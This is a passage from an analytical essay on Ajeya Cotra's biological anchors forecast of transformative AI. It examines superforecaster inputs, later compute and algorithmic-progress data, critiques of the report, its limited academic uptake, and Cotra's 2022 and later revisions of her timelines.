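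The tournament's superforecasters predicted the retail price of computing power, the cost of the largest AI experiment, and the efficiency of training image classifiers, with 31 or 32 of them answering each question. Hadshar and the institute converted the answers into inputs for Cotra's model. They kept her requirements distribution because the tournament had no question about it.

| Input or result | Cotra, 2020 | Median | Most aggressive | Most conservative |
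|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar, 2025 (tournament: 2024) | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 3.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| Years for compute prices to halve | 2.5 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 7.5 |
| Largest training run, 2025 (tournament: 2024) | $1 billion | $35 million | $70 million | $10 million |
| Years for spending to double | 2.5 | 8.4 | 6.7 | 11.2 |
| Years for algorithms to halve the requirement | 2–3.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
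| Enough compute by 2030 | 8% | 3% | 6% | 1% |
| Enough compute by 2050 | 46% | 20% | 32% | 7% |
| Enough compute by 2100 | 78% | 60% | 71% | 31% |
| Median date | 2050 | About 2090 | About 2065 | After 2100 |

In Cotra's spreadsheet, spending doubles every 2.5 years, while her text gives a doubling time of about two years up to 2040. The "most aggressive" and "most conservative" columns combine the optimistic and pessimistic ends, respectively, of the superforecasters' ranges for all three questions.

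Spending made the biggest difference to the forecast date, followed by hardware prices. Many superforecasters started from the cost of existing models and multiplied it by a modest factor. One team observed that training costs seemed stuck at around $10 million, and another expected Meta and Google to cut budgets. Cotra had instead asked how much companies could raise if they thought transformative AI was possible.

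Cotra's approach did much better. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest training run in 2023 cost $60 million, already well above the superforecasters' median for the end of 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 cost $400 million to train. By that measure, Cotra's forecast of $1 billion was too high by a factor of 2.5, while the tournament's median was too low by a factor of more than ten. Among the hardware forecasts, one team reported that five of its eight members had used outdated prices, so they predicted that computation in 2024 would cost more than it already did.

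The superforecasters were closer than Cotra on algorithms. They expected the requirement to halve every 1.6 years, though their question was about image classifiers, where Cotra also thought progress was faster. When Hadshar slowed their rate to 2.7 years, using the same factor Cotra had apparently used, the results didn't change much, so the faster rate had hardly helped them.

Cotra's limits on algorithmic progress probably explain this. The superforecasters' inputs put the medium-horizon median about nine orders of magnitude away. Without a limit, their rates would close that gap by about 2055. With a limit of three orders of magnitude, algorithmic progress stops after 16 years, and hardware and spending close the rest of the gap by about 2080, which is much closer to the published date of about 2090. If algorithmic progress is slowed so that it halves the compute needed every 2.7 years,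 the date is still about 2080, because progress still reaches the limit long before then.

The superforecasters would have thought even 2090 too early. In a survey after the tournament, they gave a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by 2070, while Cotra's model with their inputs gave about 35%. They disagreed with her largely about economics. In the tournament, they had given a 75% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed, but only about a 3% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year by then. Some of their answers also contradict each other, since growth that fast can't be more likely by 2070 than by 2100. The 2090 date is best read as a test of the model's inputs, and the spending input proved wrong within a year.

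### Crox's report card

In February 2025, John Crox compared Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of Cotra's model with five years of data from Epoch AI. Alexander used this comparison in his 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten to explain why Cotra's date now looked about 20 years too late. On Epoch AI's numbers, the physical computation available for the largest training run grew by a factor of 3.6 a year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 3.0, so effective compute grew by a factor of about 10.7. Alexander wrote that Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year. He thought they had been fairly close on spending and the price of computation, but had ignored the lengthening of training runs and underestimated algorithmic progress, expecting 30% a year rather than the actual 200%.

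For a gap of twelve orders of magnitude, roughly the distance from GPT-3 to the middle of Cotra's distribution, the waiting times are

12 ÷ log₁₀ 3.6 ≈ 22 years

12 ÷ log₁₀ 10.7 ≈ 12 years

Counting from 2020, that is 2042 against 2032.

The 10.7 is consistent with its parts, but the 3.6 is hard to reconcile with Cotra's report. If she had expected growth of 3.6 times a year throughout, her median would have been about 2042 instead of 2052. Her own rates after 2025 multiply to about 2.4 times a year, which gives 2052. Crox's figure for Davidson's original model was similar, at 2.5. Cotra expected much faster growth before 2025, while spending was still catching up, so 3.6 could describe some shorter period. Epoch AI's numbers also give 3.6 for growth in physical computation, so Alexander may have copied that figure into the wrong comparison. Either way, Cotra's long-run forecast was further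 off than it appears from his numbers.

The same division shows how much each mistake cost.

| Algorithmic progress | Growth in physical computation | Effective compute, yearly growth | Years to gain twelve orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra: halving every three years | Cotra's rate after 2025 | 2.4 times | 32 |
| Hernandez and Brown, unadjusted | Cotra's rate after 2025 | 3.1 times | 24 |
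| Epoch AI: 3 times a year | Cotra's rate after 2025 | 5.6 times | 16 |
| Epoch AI: 3 times a year | Epoch AI: 3.6 times a year | 10.7 times | 12 |

Cotra's decision to slow the published rate of algorithmic progress added eight years to the forecast, and relying on image classifiers added another eight. Alexander explains that later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019, with little left to improve. Faster growth in physical computation accounts for the remaining four years. Alexander was therefore right that algorithms were the main problem, and that correcting this one input would have brought the forecast fairly close to current ones.

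Alexander's other evidence is weaker than it looks. He wrote that Davidson's model gives about 2030 once Crox enters Epoch AI's numbers, but Crox also changed another assumption. Updating the trends alone moved the predicted date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also assumed that AI systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the work in AI research, which lowered the computation needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. That change alone gave 2032. Both together gave late 2028, which Crox adjusted to about 2030 after considering slower and faster scenarios. About half of the shift from 2040 therefore came from the new estimate of the computation needed, which Crox admitted was hard to ground in data.

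### Newer measurements of algorithmic progress

In its review of 2025, Epoch AI still used a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, and it attributed the falling cost of developing models to new training techniques and better data. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues gave a higher estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, of about sixfold a year. If physical computation also kept growing 3.6 times a year, the combined growth would reach twelve orders of magnitude in nine years.

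Algorithmic progress, however, is much harder to measure than physical computation. Crox noted that some improvements may work only for one family of models, which would make the measured rate too high. Others help large models more than small ones, which would make it too low. Cotra's model also treats algorithmic progress and physical computation as independent. If Barnett is right that researchers need computation to test their ideas, a slowdown in physical computation would slow algorithmic progress too.

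All of these estimates measure performance on tests that researchers can see and work towards. Cotra had slowed her rate because she expected slower progress on a transformative model than on such tests. AI systems have not yet transformed economic growth, so nobody can measure how fast the computation needed to do so has fallen. Her reason for the adjustment could still prove partly right, even though the rate she started from was far too slow.

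### Would a sensitivity analysis have exposed the error?

None of the critics of these inputs anticipated the full size of the error, and Cotra had identified the weak input before any of them did. Barnett pointed out that the report used single numbers where it should have used ranges, but he expected slower progress. The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress but missed the growth in spending. nostalgebraist noted that the evidence was thin without saying in which direction it erred. Hobbhahn came closest by asking for both ranges and faster algorithmic progress, though his rate was only about half as fast as Epoch AI's later figure.

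Alexander suggests that if Cotra had entered the trends as distributions, a formal sensitivity analysis could have shown that algorithmic progress was crucial and given more weight to very early dates. Such an analysis varies each input over a plausible range and measures how much the result changes. Cotra had done this informally, with her conservative and aggressive forecasts and a spreadsheet that anyone could change, but she still gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median.

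Many people believed that algorithmic progress hardly mattered to the forecast. In Alexander's 2022 essay, the OpenPhil character defends the model by saying that it "isn't very sensitive to changes in that term", and that a reader could set it to "some kind of crazy high value". This was roughly true with Cotra's limits on total algorithmic progress in place. If algorithms had improved threefold a year from 2025, the medium-horizon anchor would have used up its three orders of magnitude in a little over six years and then gained nothing more. Its median date would have moved by less than a year, compared with about eight years without the limit. An analyst who varied only the speed of progress and kept the limit fixed would have concluded that the input was unimportant.

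Even if the analyst had also removed the limits, the analysis would still have ranked the requirements distribution first, and Cotra had already spent most of her time there. The studies available in 2020 supported halving times of 13 to 36 months. That range moves the medium-horizon date by about seven years, from 2039 to 2046, while switching from the short-horizon to the long-horizon anchor moves the date by almost 20. The analysis would have given Cotra good reason to spend a few more weeks on algorithms, but threefold yearly progress means a halving time of under eight months, well below the published range.

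Hadshar cites an Epoch AI estimate that put the halving time at nine months. That estimate required measuring progress on harder tasks, and it came out in December 2022, more than two years after Cotra released her draft. In 2020, she could still have made her range wide enough to include such a rate, as Barnett and Hobbhahn later recommended. Her median might have stayed near 2050, but she would have given the 2030s a higher probability.

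## How far academics took up the report

Nearly all the critics discussed so far wrote on forums or blogs, or at Open Philanthropy's request. Cotra's report seems never to have appeared in a journal or on arXiv, where scientists post papers before peer review, and it remains a draft in a shared folder. Several academics reviewed it for Open Philanthropy, but unlike a journal's referees, they couldn't hold up publication until Cotra had answered them.

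Researchers have cited different versions of the report. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) links to a Google Docs file. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, link to the LessWrong post, spell out "TAI" in the report's title, and date the report to July 2020, two months before Cotra posted it. Software that counts citations could easily treat these as two different works, so a low count would be weak evidence that few academics took up the report.

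More than 100 posts and comments on the forums link to *Draft report on AI timelines*. In one of them, from August 2022, the author urged alignment researchers to also put their best forum posts on arXiv. The author argued that papers there show up in Google Scholar and gather citations, and that people writing for machine-learning conferences look more credible citing a paper than a forum post. A commenter gave the example of a post that became a paper, which other researchers cited 7 times in its first year and 50 times after that.

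Other commenters described how much work this took. One had spent 89 hours turning a post into a paper. Another had submitted a post to arXiv as a simple PDF. The moderators rejected it as a blog post, then rejected a properly typeset version too. Cotra's long, unfinished report would have taken much more work.

### What economists took from it

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is one of the few works to build directly on Cotra's approach. It is a model of how AI automation would affect the world economy, and it cites Cotra and Moravec as inspirations for linking computation to the share of work that AI can do. Cotra estimated a single threshold, the training compute for a transformative model. GATE instead lets automation spread gradually as effective compute grows:

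share of tasks automated = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ T + Δ) ÷ Δ

C is the effective compute behind the best model, adjusted for how long the model can compute while working on a task. T is the amount needed to automate essentially every task in the economy. The automated share of tasks starts to rise above its initial value, f₀, when C is Δ orders of magnitude below T. If Δ is 4, each tenfold increase in C after that automates another quarter of the tasks that people did at the start.

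Epoch AI sets T at about 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP and lets users choose a value from 10³³ to 10⁴¹. The default lies between Cotra's medium-horizon and long-horizon medians, and the upper limit equals her evolution anchor. GATE therefore keeps much of her uncertainty about the requirement, but that uncertainty matters less if compute grows faster. Effective compute would take about eight years to grow from 10³³ to 10⁴¹ FLOP at the 10.7-fold yearly rate that Crox took from Epoch AI's data, compared with more than 20 years at Cotra's rates.

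Epoch AI also defends this kind of forecasting by citing an early success of Moravec's. Yudkowsky used Moravec's later predictions as evidence that the method never works. In 1976 Moravec calculated that the brain's visual cortex was 1.6 million times as powerful as the computers then used for machine vision. If processing power doubled every two years, computers would close that gap in about 41 years, around 2017. They did become very good at recognising images at about that time. This is a fair counterexample to the claim that the method never works, although it was chosen with hindsight and vision is a much narrower target than general intelligence.

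Korinek and Suh, two economists at the University of Virginia, also rank tasks by the computation a machine needs to perform them in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They ask what happens to wages as machines take over harder tasks. In their model, wages eventually collapse if human tasks can only get so difficult, because machines end up doing all of them, but wages can keep rising forever if there is no such limit and enough very difficult tasks remain.

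Korinek and Suh cite Carlsmith's report on the brain's computation to support the case with a limit, and they discuss Davidson's model in their review of earlier work. Carlsmith and Davidson were Cotra's colleagues at Open Philanthropy. But Korinek and Suh based their two scenarios for general AI, with full automation in 20 years or in five, on a range that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton gave in May 2023. They needed a way to order tasks by difficulty and a couple of plausible dates, neither of which required a distribution over training compute.

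### Mentions in other fields

In philosophy, Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) cites Cotra's model alongside a Metaculus forecast and a survey of AI experts, and reports that the model gives a probability above 65% for transformative AI by 2070. Carlsmith's own estimate is also about 65%, for systems that can plan and that understand how they might gain power over people. He says his views draw partly on Open Philanthropy's investigations, including Cotra's, so his agreement isn't independent support. Most of the paper depends little on the date, because he then assumes that such systems are possible and asks whether people would build them.

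*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, mentions the report among earlier work. It credits the framework to Carlsmith and Cotra, and describes it as relating training compute to the "effective horizon length" of the tasks AI must do to be transformative. This is slightly misleading, because Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience a model needs during training before it gets a useful signal. METR measured how long human professionals take on tasks that a finished AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. A model trained with immediate feedback on every word could still complete a task that takes a person all day, so METR's results can't be entered directly into Cotra's formula.

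A leading paper on training compute doesn't cite the report. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected data on 123 important systems and found that training compute had doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. They certainly knew of Cotra's work, since one of them, Hobbhahn, reviewed it for Open Philanthropy, which was also funding Sevilla. But they were measuring what developers had already done, so they didn't need a forecast.

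### Criticism of the method

Published academic criticism of Cotra's method appears to be rare. One of the more detailed assessments comes from a research institute, and another from two industry scientists.

In a review of AI forecasting for RAND, a nonprofit policy research organisation, Sarma and colleagues call Cotra's framework the most influential of those based on computation. Their main objection is that the step from the brain's computation to general AI is "assumed rather than demonstrated". They add that estimates of the brain's computation vary by orders of magnitude, and that algorithmic progress is hard to forecast because companies may keep their best improvements secret.

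They exaggerate when they write that "modest changes in biological efficiency estimates" can move the forecast by decades. Hobbhahn's thirtyfold cut in the model's computation moved the medium-horizon date by only seven years. A shift of decades would require a change of several orders of magnitude, though published estimates of the brain's computation differ by that much.

Sarma and colleagues also say that nobody has systematically replicated or stress-tested Cotra's model or Davidson's extension of it. Hadshar had run Cotra's model with tournament forecasters' inputs, and Crox had compared Davidson's with five years of data. Neither effort was the kind of standing, independent programme that RAND recommends, in which an institution challenges a model's assumptions and keeps checking its predictions, as in climate science. The review is unusual as outside scrutiny because large language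 models drafted most of the text, under the direction of researchers who checked it, and because Sarma and colleagues thank Cotra and Kokotajlo for feedback. They also cite Karnofsky's essay on bounds as a source for updates that moved the forecast earlier, but the essay contains no such updates.

The more specific critique is Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an entry in Open Philanthropy's contest for challenges to its views. Ari Allyn-Feuer has a doctorate in bioinformatics and worked on AI at the drug company GSK. Ted Sanders, a physicist by training, was an engineer at OpenAI. They considered Cotra's overall approach sound but thought her figure for the brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, was far too low, for two reasons:

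- Cotra treated a synapse as a single number. Another group had tried to reproduce the signals of one real neuron with an artificial network, and needed about 1,000 artificial neurons. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raised the estimate by three orders of magnitude for this.
- She counted computation only when a neuron fires, about once a second. But a neuron is also computing when it "decides" not to fire, and it could fire about 100 times a second. This adds two more.

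Their own figure is therefore 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP per second. They wrote that all of Cotra's anchors depend on her lower figure, but the evolution anchor does not, because it is estimated from the computation in worms' nervous systems.

They thought Cotra had overestimated how much training data would be needed. People learn their jobs from about 30 years of continuous experience, and the genome is too small to hold the results of vastly more computation than that, so they preferred the lifetime anchor. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, which puts training at around 10³⁰ FLOP. A second estimate, based on a chip company's figures, gave nearly 10³⁵ FLOP. The two corrections largely cancel out, and their range for training is no higher than Cotra's.

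They disagree with Cotra much more about the cost of running the model after training. Their definition requires AI to do nearly all valuable work for $25 an hour or less. They assume that an Nvidia H100 chip does about 10¹⁵ useful FLOP per second and costs $2.50 an hour.

| | Cotra | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per second to run the model | 10¹⁶ | 10²⁰ to 10²¹ |
| FLOP to train it | Median about 10³⁵ | 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ |
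| Cost per hour at 2023 prices | $25 | $250,000 to $2.5 million |

Running costs would already have met Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's target in 2023 if they had used Cotra's figure. Their own figure, 10²⁰ FLOP per second, required hardware and software together to improve by about five orders of magnitude, and they gave that a 16% chance by 2043. The evidence since then favours a lower figure, at least for some work. AI agents complete software tasks that take people hours, and no agent is given the 100,000 H100s that 10²⁰ FLOP per second would require. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had allowed for this possibility, since they thought AI might need 10,000 times less computation than a brain.

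Their forecast is so low mainly because they multiplied the probabilities of ten steps, including cheap robots, enough chip factories, and no delay from war or regulation, to get 0.4%. The brain figure matters less, since the product would still be only 2.5% if the step about running costs were certain. Most of their disagreement with Cotra is about obstacles that her model leaves out.

### Why so few academics responded

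In his 2021 article on the state of expert opinion, Karnofsky argued that AI forecasting belongs to no academic field. Cotra's question draws on machine learning, neuroscience, animal behaviour and the statistics of curve fitting, and no job or qualification covers all of these. He also doubted that it was the right kind of question for a university department. He wrote that political scientists study how voters and governments interact but leave building election-forecasting models to others. He didn't want to rely on AI researchers alone either, which he compared to asking solar energy companies to forecast climate change.

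Karnofsky ran the organisation that produced the report, and his explanation conveniently accounts for the lack of academic endorsement. Academic journals do publish work on when advanced AI will arrive. In 2025, a large survey of AI researchers appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, and the results of the forecasting tournament appeared in the *International Journal of Forecasting*. But surveys and tournaments are established methods that referees know how to judge. It is much harder to think of a suitable referee for a calculation that combines neuroscience, animal biology and corporate budgets, so Karnofsky's explanation is at least partly right.

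People who did study AI forecasting had other priorities. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda published a month before Cotra's draft, accepts that timeline forecasts matter for preventing catastrophes but argues that they are probably less valuable than they could be, because they predict "abstract, poorly defined notions" such as human-level machine intelligence. It suggests that surveys would be more useful for shorter-term forecasts. Cotra's definition in terms of economic growth partly answers the complaint about vagueness, though the date she forecasts is still decades away.

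The report's informal format probably mattered less than the advice to use arXiv implies. Sevilla and colleagues cite two Alignment Forum posts and a Google Docs file, so they were willing to use informal sources. Korinek and Suh cite reports by Carlsmith and Davidson that Open Philanthropy had also published itself, but those reports were finished and had permanent pages on its website. An economist might reasonably hesitate to build on the numbers in the biological anchors report when their author had described them as "very much in flux".

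Karnofsky also raised the possibility that the real experts found the subject too silly to reply to. Some may have, but their silence is poor evidence of this, since experts who had never heard of the report would also have been silent. He hoped that if his claims became better known, someone with a devastating counterargument would come forward. Finishing Cotra's report and submitting it to a journal was an obvious way to find such a person for her part of the argument, but there is no sign that anyone tried to do this.

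## Which criticisms changed how the report was used

Cotra left the report as a draft, but in August 2022 she moved her own median forecast for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, she listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, and this list is the best evidence of which objections had persuaded her.

She now gave a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. In 2020 she had given 15% by 2036 and 50% by 2050. To show the size of the change, she compared the old and new odds for 2036:

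(0.35 ÷ 0.65) ÷ (0.15 ÷ 0.85) ≈ 3

Cotra's revised forecast implied that what she had learned or worked out since 2020 was about three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. For 2050 the factor was only 1.5, so her estimates had changed most for the early years.

Readers noticed an odd curve in Cotra's new numbers. Her probability rose from 10% to 60% between about 2026 and 2050, but by only five percentage points from 2026 to 2030 and then by 20 from 2030 to 2036. After 2040 the yearly chance fell from almost 4% to 1%. One reply explained the drop by arguing that the spending boom would be hard to sustain once training runs cost tens of billions of dollars. Another participant thought this explanation worked only if one was confident that spending would slow right around 2040. Cotra expected her numbers to be "pretty volatile", and they look more like separate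 judgements about each date than the output of her 2020 program with new inputs.

### Her reasons for expecting AI sooner

Her main reason was that she now thought a less capable model would suffice. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought a model that could automate most machine-learning research would probably be enough, because the resulting systems could soon help automate the rest of science. She reasoned that if people needed ten years to build an AI scientist, AI systems that made the field ten times faster would reduce that to one year.

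Cotra credited conversations with Shulman and Christiano for this change. The closest published criticism came from Kokotajlo, who wanted to use her model to forecast a "point of no return" for AI risk instead of transformative AI. But Cotra wasn't sure what "point of no return" meant, and her own argument differed from his.

One reader objected that her example treats human labour as the main bottleneck in AI research, when researchers also need computing power to run experiments. If researchers spent half of the ten years waiting for experiments, and AI sped up only the other half tenfold, the total would fall to five and a half years rather than one.

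Cotra also put more weight on shorter horizon lengths. She had favoured longer ones because she thought a transformative model must learn difficult new skills efficiently. She had since seen little evidence that training for this was getting cheaper, but she decided that the first transformative models might not need the ability, since coding models working close to what they had trained on could speed up AI research first. Shah and Kokotajlo had also wanted more weight on short horizons, and she thanked Kokotajlo for discussing the subject. She ended up close to their position, though her argument depended on lowering the requirements for a transformative model.

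Cotra's third reason most clearly matches an earlier criticism. Kokotajlo and other commenters had asked in 2020 about simply scaling GPT-3 up to the size of a brain, and Cotra had told them to put more weight on the short-horizon anchor. Two years later, she gave significant weight to a separate "GPT-N" anchor, with a horizon of about one second instead of 32. That lowers the short-horizon median from 10³¹ FLOP to about 3 × 10²⁹. With her 2020 rates of progress and her corrected price of computation, a developer could afford such a run in about 2030. Cotra said she had thought of this possibility before, but found it more important once she had lowered her bar for transformative AI.

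Her fourth reason was that she had extended past progress in hardware and algorithms as if it would continue by itself, whereas profitable AI would attract more research money and AI systems might do some of the research. Shulman had raised this, and Davidson had worked it out in detail. Alexander wrote on the wiki page *Ajeya Cotra* that reading Davidson's framework accounted for part of her move to 2040. Davidson's own median of 2043 therefore gives hers little independent support.

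Only two of Cotra's reasons for shortening her timelines came mainly from new AI results. Deep learning had kept improving with scale, which made her modestly more confident in an assumption she already held. Some benchmark scores had also risen faster than forecasters predicted, but she hadn't followed particular abilities closely and didn't know how much this should change her view. A reader pointed out that most of the surprise came from two benchmarks, where developers had combined familiar techniques with a lot of computation.

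Last, she corrected her starting price of computation by a factor of nearly ten. Commenters under Barnett's post had made a related point six months earlier, but it isn't clear whether they influenced her.

### The correction she didn't make

These reasons did not include a faster measured rate of algorithmic progress. One reader asked whether Cotra still thought efficiency doubled every two and a half years, since Sevilla had suggested that newer data pointed to about one year. Another cited the 16-month figure from Hernandez and Brown but partly agreed with her reasons for caution.

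Cotra's fourth reason does imply that algorithmic progress will speed up as investment grows and AI systems contribute. But progress was already much faster than she had assumed. Although her new median was closer to later forecasts, she had not corrected this error, which was her largest measurable one.

A commenter on Alexander's retrospective argued, less charitably, that if Cotra could shorten her timeline in several ways without changing that rate, the 2020 model must have been flexible enough to produce an earlier date from the start. The commenter also found it suspicious that she had moved in the same direction as the people around her, though she did so before ChatGPT came out. Cotra attributed most of the changes to thinking more and talking with people, not to events in the world.

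Cotra openly discussed what might have biased her. Admitting a large error could make her earlier work look unreasonable, so she had an incentive to update too slowly. On the other hand, most of her friends expected AI soon, and earlier dates made her choice of career look better. She had "constantly" heard that her timelines were too long. She thought most economists and machine-learning researchers would call them too short, but she hardly ever heard that criticism. The critics she heard from were therefore a biased sample, and she admitted she was less curious about the other side than she should be.

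### Evidence for later dates

Cotra also gave reasons for expecting AI later, though she found them much weaker. Companies had been slower than she expected to turn language models into useful products. She also had to account for a 2022 result known as Chinchilla, which showed that developers get the best results for their computation if data grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Her formula made the necessary data grow more slowly, as the number of parameters to the power of 0.8.

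Several readers didn't see why a better way to train models should delay transformative AI. It causes a delay if the model must have as many parameters as Cotra derived from the brain, because training a model of that size in the recommended way takes more data and computation. At about 30 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, the ratio one commenter gave, it would need roughly a hundred times the data in Cotra's short-horizon estimate, which would add about five years at her rates of progress. If the model only has to reach a certain level of performance, a smaller one trained on more data will get there sooner.

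The readers' objection is good, because nobody has shown that a transformative model must be the size of a brain. But it also applies to Cotra's whole method, which began by fixing the model's size. Another reader asked where the data would come from, citing nostalgebraist's estimate of about 3.2 trillion tokens of public text, while the report's median estimate called for 22 trillion data points.

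### What the new date changed in practice

Cotra wasn't sure that moving her forecast from 2050 to 2040 should change many decisions. In theory, it meant spending more on AI risk relative to other causes, such as biological risk. But Open Philanthropy already couldn't spend as much on AI as it wanted, because it lacked people to find and assess grants. It had also never relied on her report alone, since Karnofsky drew on several other reports in *Where AI Forecasting Stands Today* on Cold Takes.

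Cotra expected the biggest effect to be on how people talked, since she and others would be less sheepish about expressing urgency when recruiting. She was also considering whether fairly limited AI systems could do a lot of alignment research in the months before more dangerous ones arrived.

Most people heard only the new median of 2040. *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (Stein-Perlman, 2022) reported the change in two sentences. A reader asked for the title to include the 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, so that nobody would think "we're ok until 2040".

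### Cotra's forecast after 2022

Cotra's later changes had less to do with critics of the report. In late 2023 she began funding tests of AI agents on tasks that take experts between 15 minutes and a few hours. She expected progress at a pace similar to that on an earlier mathematics benchmark, where AI systems reached near-perfect scores about two and a half years after its release. Around the turn of 2025, she wrote that agents were on course to master the new tests in 12 to 18 months, and gave this as the main reason her timelines had become much shorter.

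She also described evidence for longer timelines. She had expected AI assistants to be booking flights and doing simple shopping by then, but she still got almost no use from them. She told Kokotajlo that if those assistants had arrived as well, her timelines would have matched his.

By then Cotra deferred heavily to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and to engineers there and at METR, who had more experience with current systems. Her dates were slightly later than his. She gave a 25% chance by about 2028, and 50% by 2031 or 2032, of a roughly tenfold increase in the labour available for AI research, a milestone short of transformative AI. Her 2020 model gave about 5% by 2028 and 9 to 11% by 2031 or 2032, so a reader calculated that her probabilities had risen about fivefold. The comparison is loose because the 2020 model forecast when somebody could afford to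 train a far more capable system.

### What happened to each objection

The table sorts the main objections by outcome. "Adopted" means Cotra made roughly the change the critic wanted, or a successor model included it. "Conceded" means she or Karnofsky accepted the point but did not change the numbers.

| Objection | Main critics | Response | Visible change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training needs less compute | Kokotajlo, Byrnes, Hobbhahn | Cotra added a GPT-N anchor | Part of her move to 2040 | Partly adopted |
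| Horizons should be shorter | Shah, Kokotajlo | Cotra agreed, with a new argument | More weight on short horizons | Adopted |
| Investment and AI will speed up research | Shulman, Davidson | Cotra agreed | Davidson's successor model | Adopted |
| Algorithms improve faster | Hobbhahn, readers of the update | Cotra had invited readers to change her rate | Hobbhahn and Crox used faster rates | Conceded |
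| Fixed trends hide uncertainty | Barnett, Hobbhahn | Cotra agreed about algorithms in 2020 | Hobbhahn widened his forecast by hand | Conceded |
| Data and training tasks may be the bottleneck | A reader of Yudkowsky's essay | Karnofsky found this compelling | None | Conceded |
| Hardware and spending will grow more slowly | Barnett, superforecasters | Cotra kept her hardware rate | Hadshar's run with a median of about 2090 | Set aside |
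| Averaging the anchors loses information | Roodman | Forum readers defended averaging | None | Set aside |
| Scaling may never be enough | Lin | Cotra became more confident in scaling | None in her forecast | Set aside |
| The evolution anchor is too low | Sempere, Erdil | Shah said it barely mattered | None in her forecast | Set aside |
| Biology tells us nothing about dates | Yudkowsky | Karnofsky answered at length | None at Open Philanthropy, by Yudkowsky's account | Set aside |

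Hobbhahn posted his revision three months after Cotra's update, and Hadshar published hers in 2023, so neither publication could have caused the move to 2040. Cotra may, however, have seen Hobbhahn's solicited review earlier.

Cotra kept her hardware rate because she understood that prices had roughly followed it since 2020, and this reason has held up. Her answer to doubts about scaling would be stronger now than it was in 2022, when she could say only that deep learning hadn't hit a wall.

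Cotra seems not to have published a reply to Roodman. Later modellers mostly avoided the problem he raised by not combining anchors. Kokotajlo used a single distribution, and Epoch AI used an adjustable threshold in GATE.

Yudkowsky's objection got the fullest reply, and it proved only partly right. Cotra's calculations about algorithms were wrong, but deep learning wasn't replaced. In her update, Cotra also rejected the idea that AI might suddenly become general when somebody stumbles on a "deep core of intelligence". A reader asked whether the ability to automate AI research wasn't such a core. The reply was that coding models already automated a little of the work and would gradually take over more. The length of tasks agents can complete has grown steadily, which fits this account better than a sudden jump. The argument over the whole method continued into 2026, when a LessWrong user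 wrote *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*.

In his retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander also argued that the "seconds" anchor was wrong because AI systems could already do most tasks that take people seconds, and many that take hours, without being AGI. But he confused the length of a task with the wait for feedback during training, as METR did in describing the report, so his evidence doesn't count against Cotra's shift towards short horizons.

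Readers of the update also brought up regulation. One argued that governments could easily control computing power, because chip factories are few and expensive, and that a 20-year delay would make every forecast that ignored politics look bad. Cotra had allowed for regulation in her personal estimate in 2020 but didn't model it. Another reader expected governments to act too late or to want the technology for themselves.

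### What readers said had changed their minds

Some readers kept the report's structure but disputed the amount of compute. Kokotajlo gives the clearest account of doing this. When people asked about his timelines, he first asked whether they had read the report. He told those who had why he thought the compute requirement should be lower, and explained to the rest why every discussion should start from Cotra's framework. Another forum user said they had updated mostly towards the lifetime anchor, with a smaller reduction because nobody had yet built transformative AI with so little compute.

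In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, the respondent who had worked at a research centre named two main influences, the work that began with Cotra's report and METR's measurements of how long a task AI agents can complete. The respondent thought Cotra's dates were too late mainly because she had left out how AI would speed up its own development, and said Davidson's report on this had changed views more than a more careful defence of the biology would have. It is doubtful that this omission explains the error so far. Alexander wrote in February 2026 that such acceleration had barely begun to have effects, while faster algorithmic progress was already measurable.

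Yudkowsky believed his critique had "roughly zero impact" on Open Philanthropy, and said he had expected this. Another participant thought he was judging the organisation too harshly. This participant argued that many people in effective altruism had expected AI even later than Cotra did, so her report had moved them in the right direction, and that its footnotes mentioned advisers with shorter timelines.

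Yudkowsky persuaded some readers of his premise but not of his conclusion. One commenter on Alexander's 2022 essay agreed that AI would need a new paradigm, but saw this as a reason to expect AI later and was willing to treat Cotra's date as the earliest likely one.

Barnett had criticised the report for predicting AI too soon, but later moved his own forecast earlier. In *Updating my AI timelines*, he said he had built a model he trusted more than his intuition, had thought more about AI speeding up AI research, and had previously underestimated what developers gain from scaling. He also took more seriously the possibility that companies would soon spend $10 billion to $100 billion on training, which brought him closer to Cotra's original view on spending.

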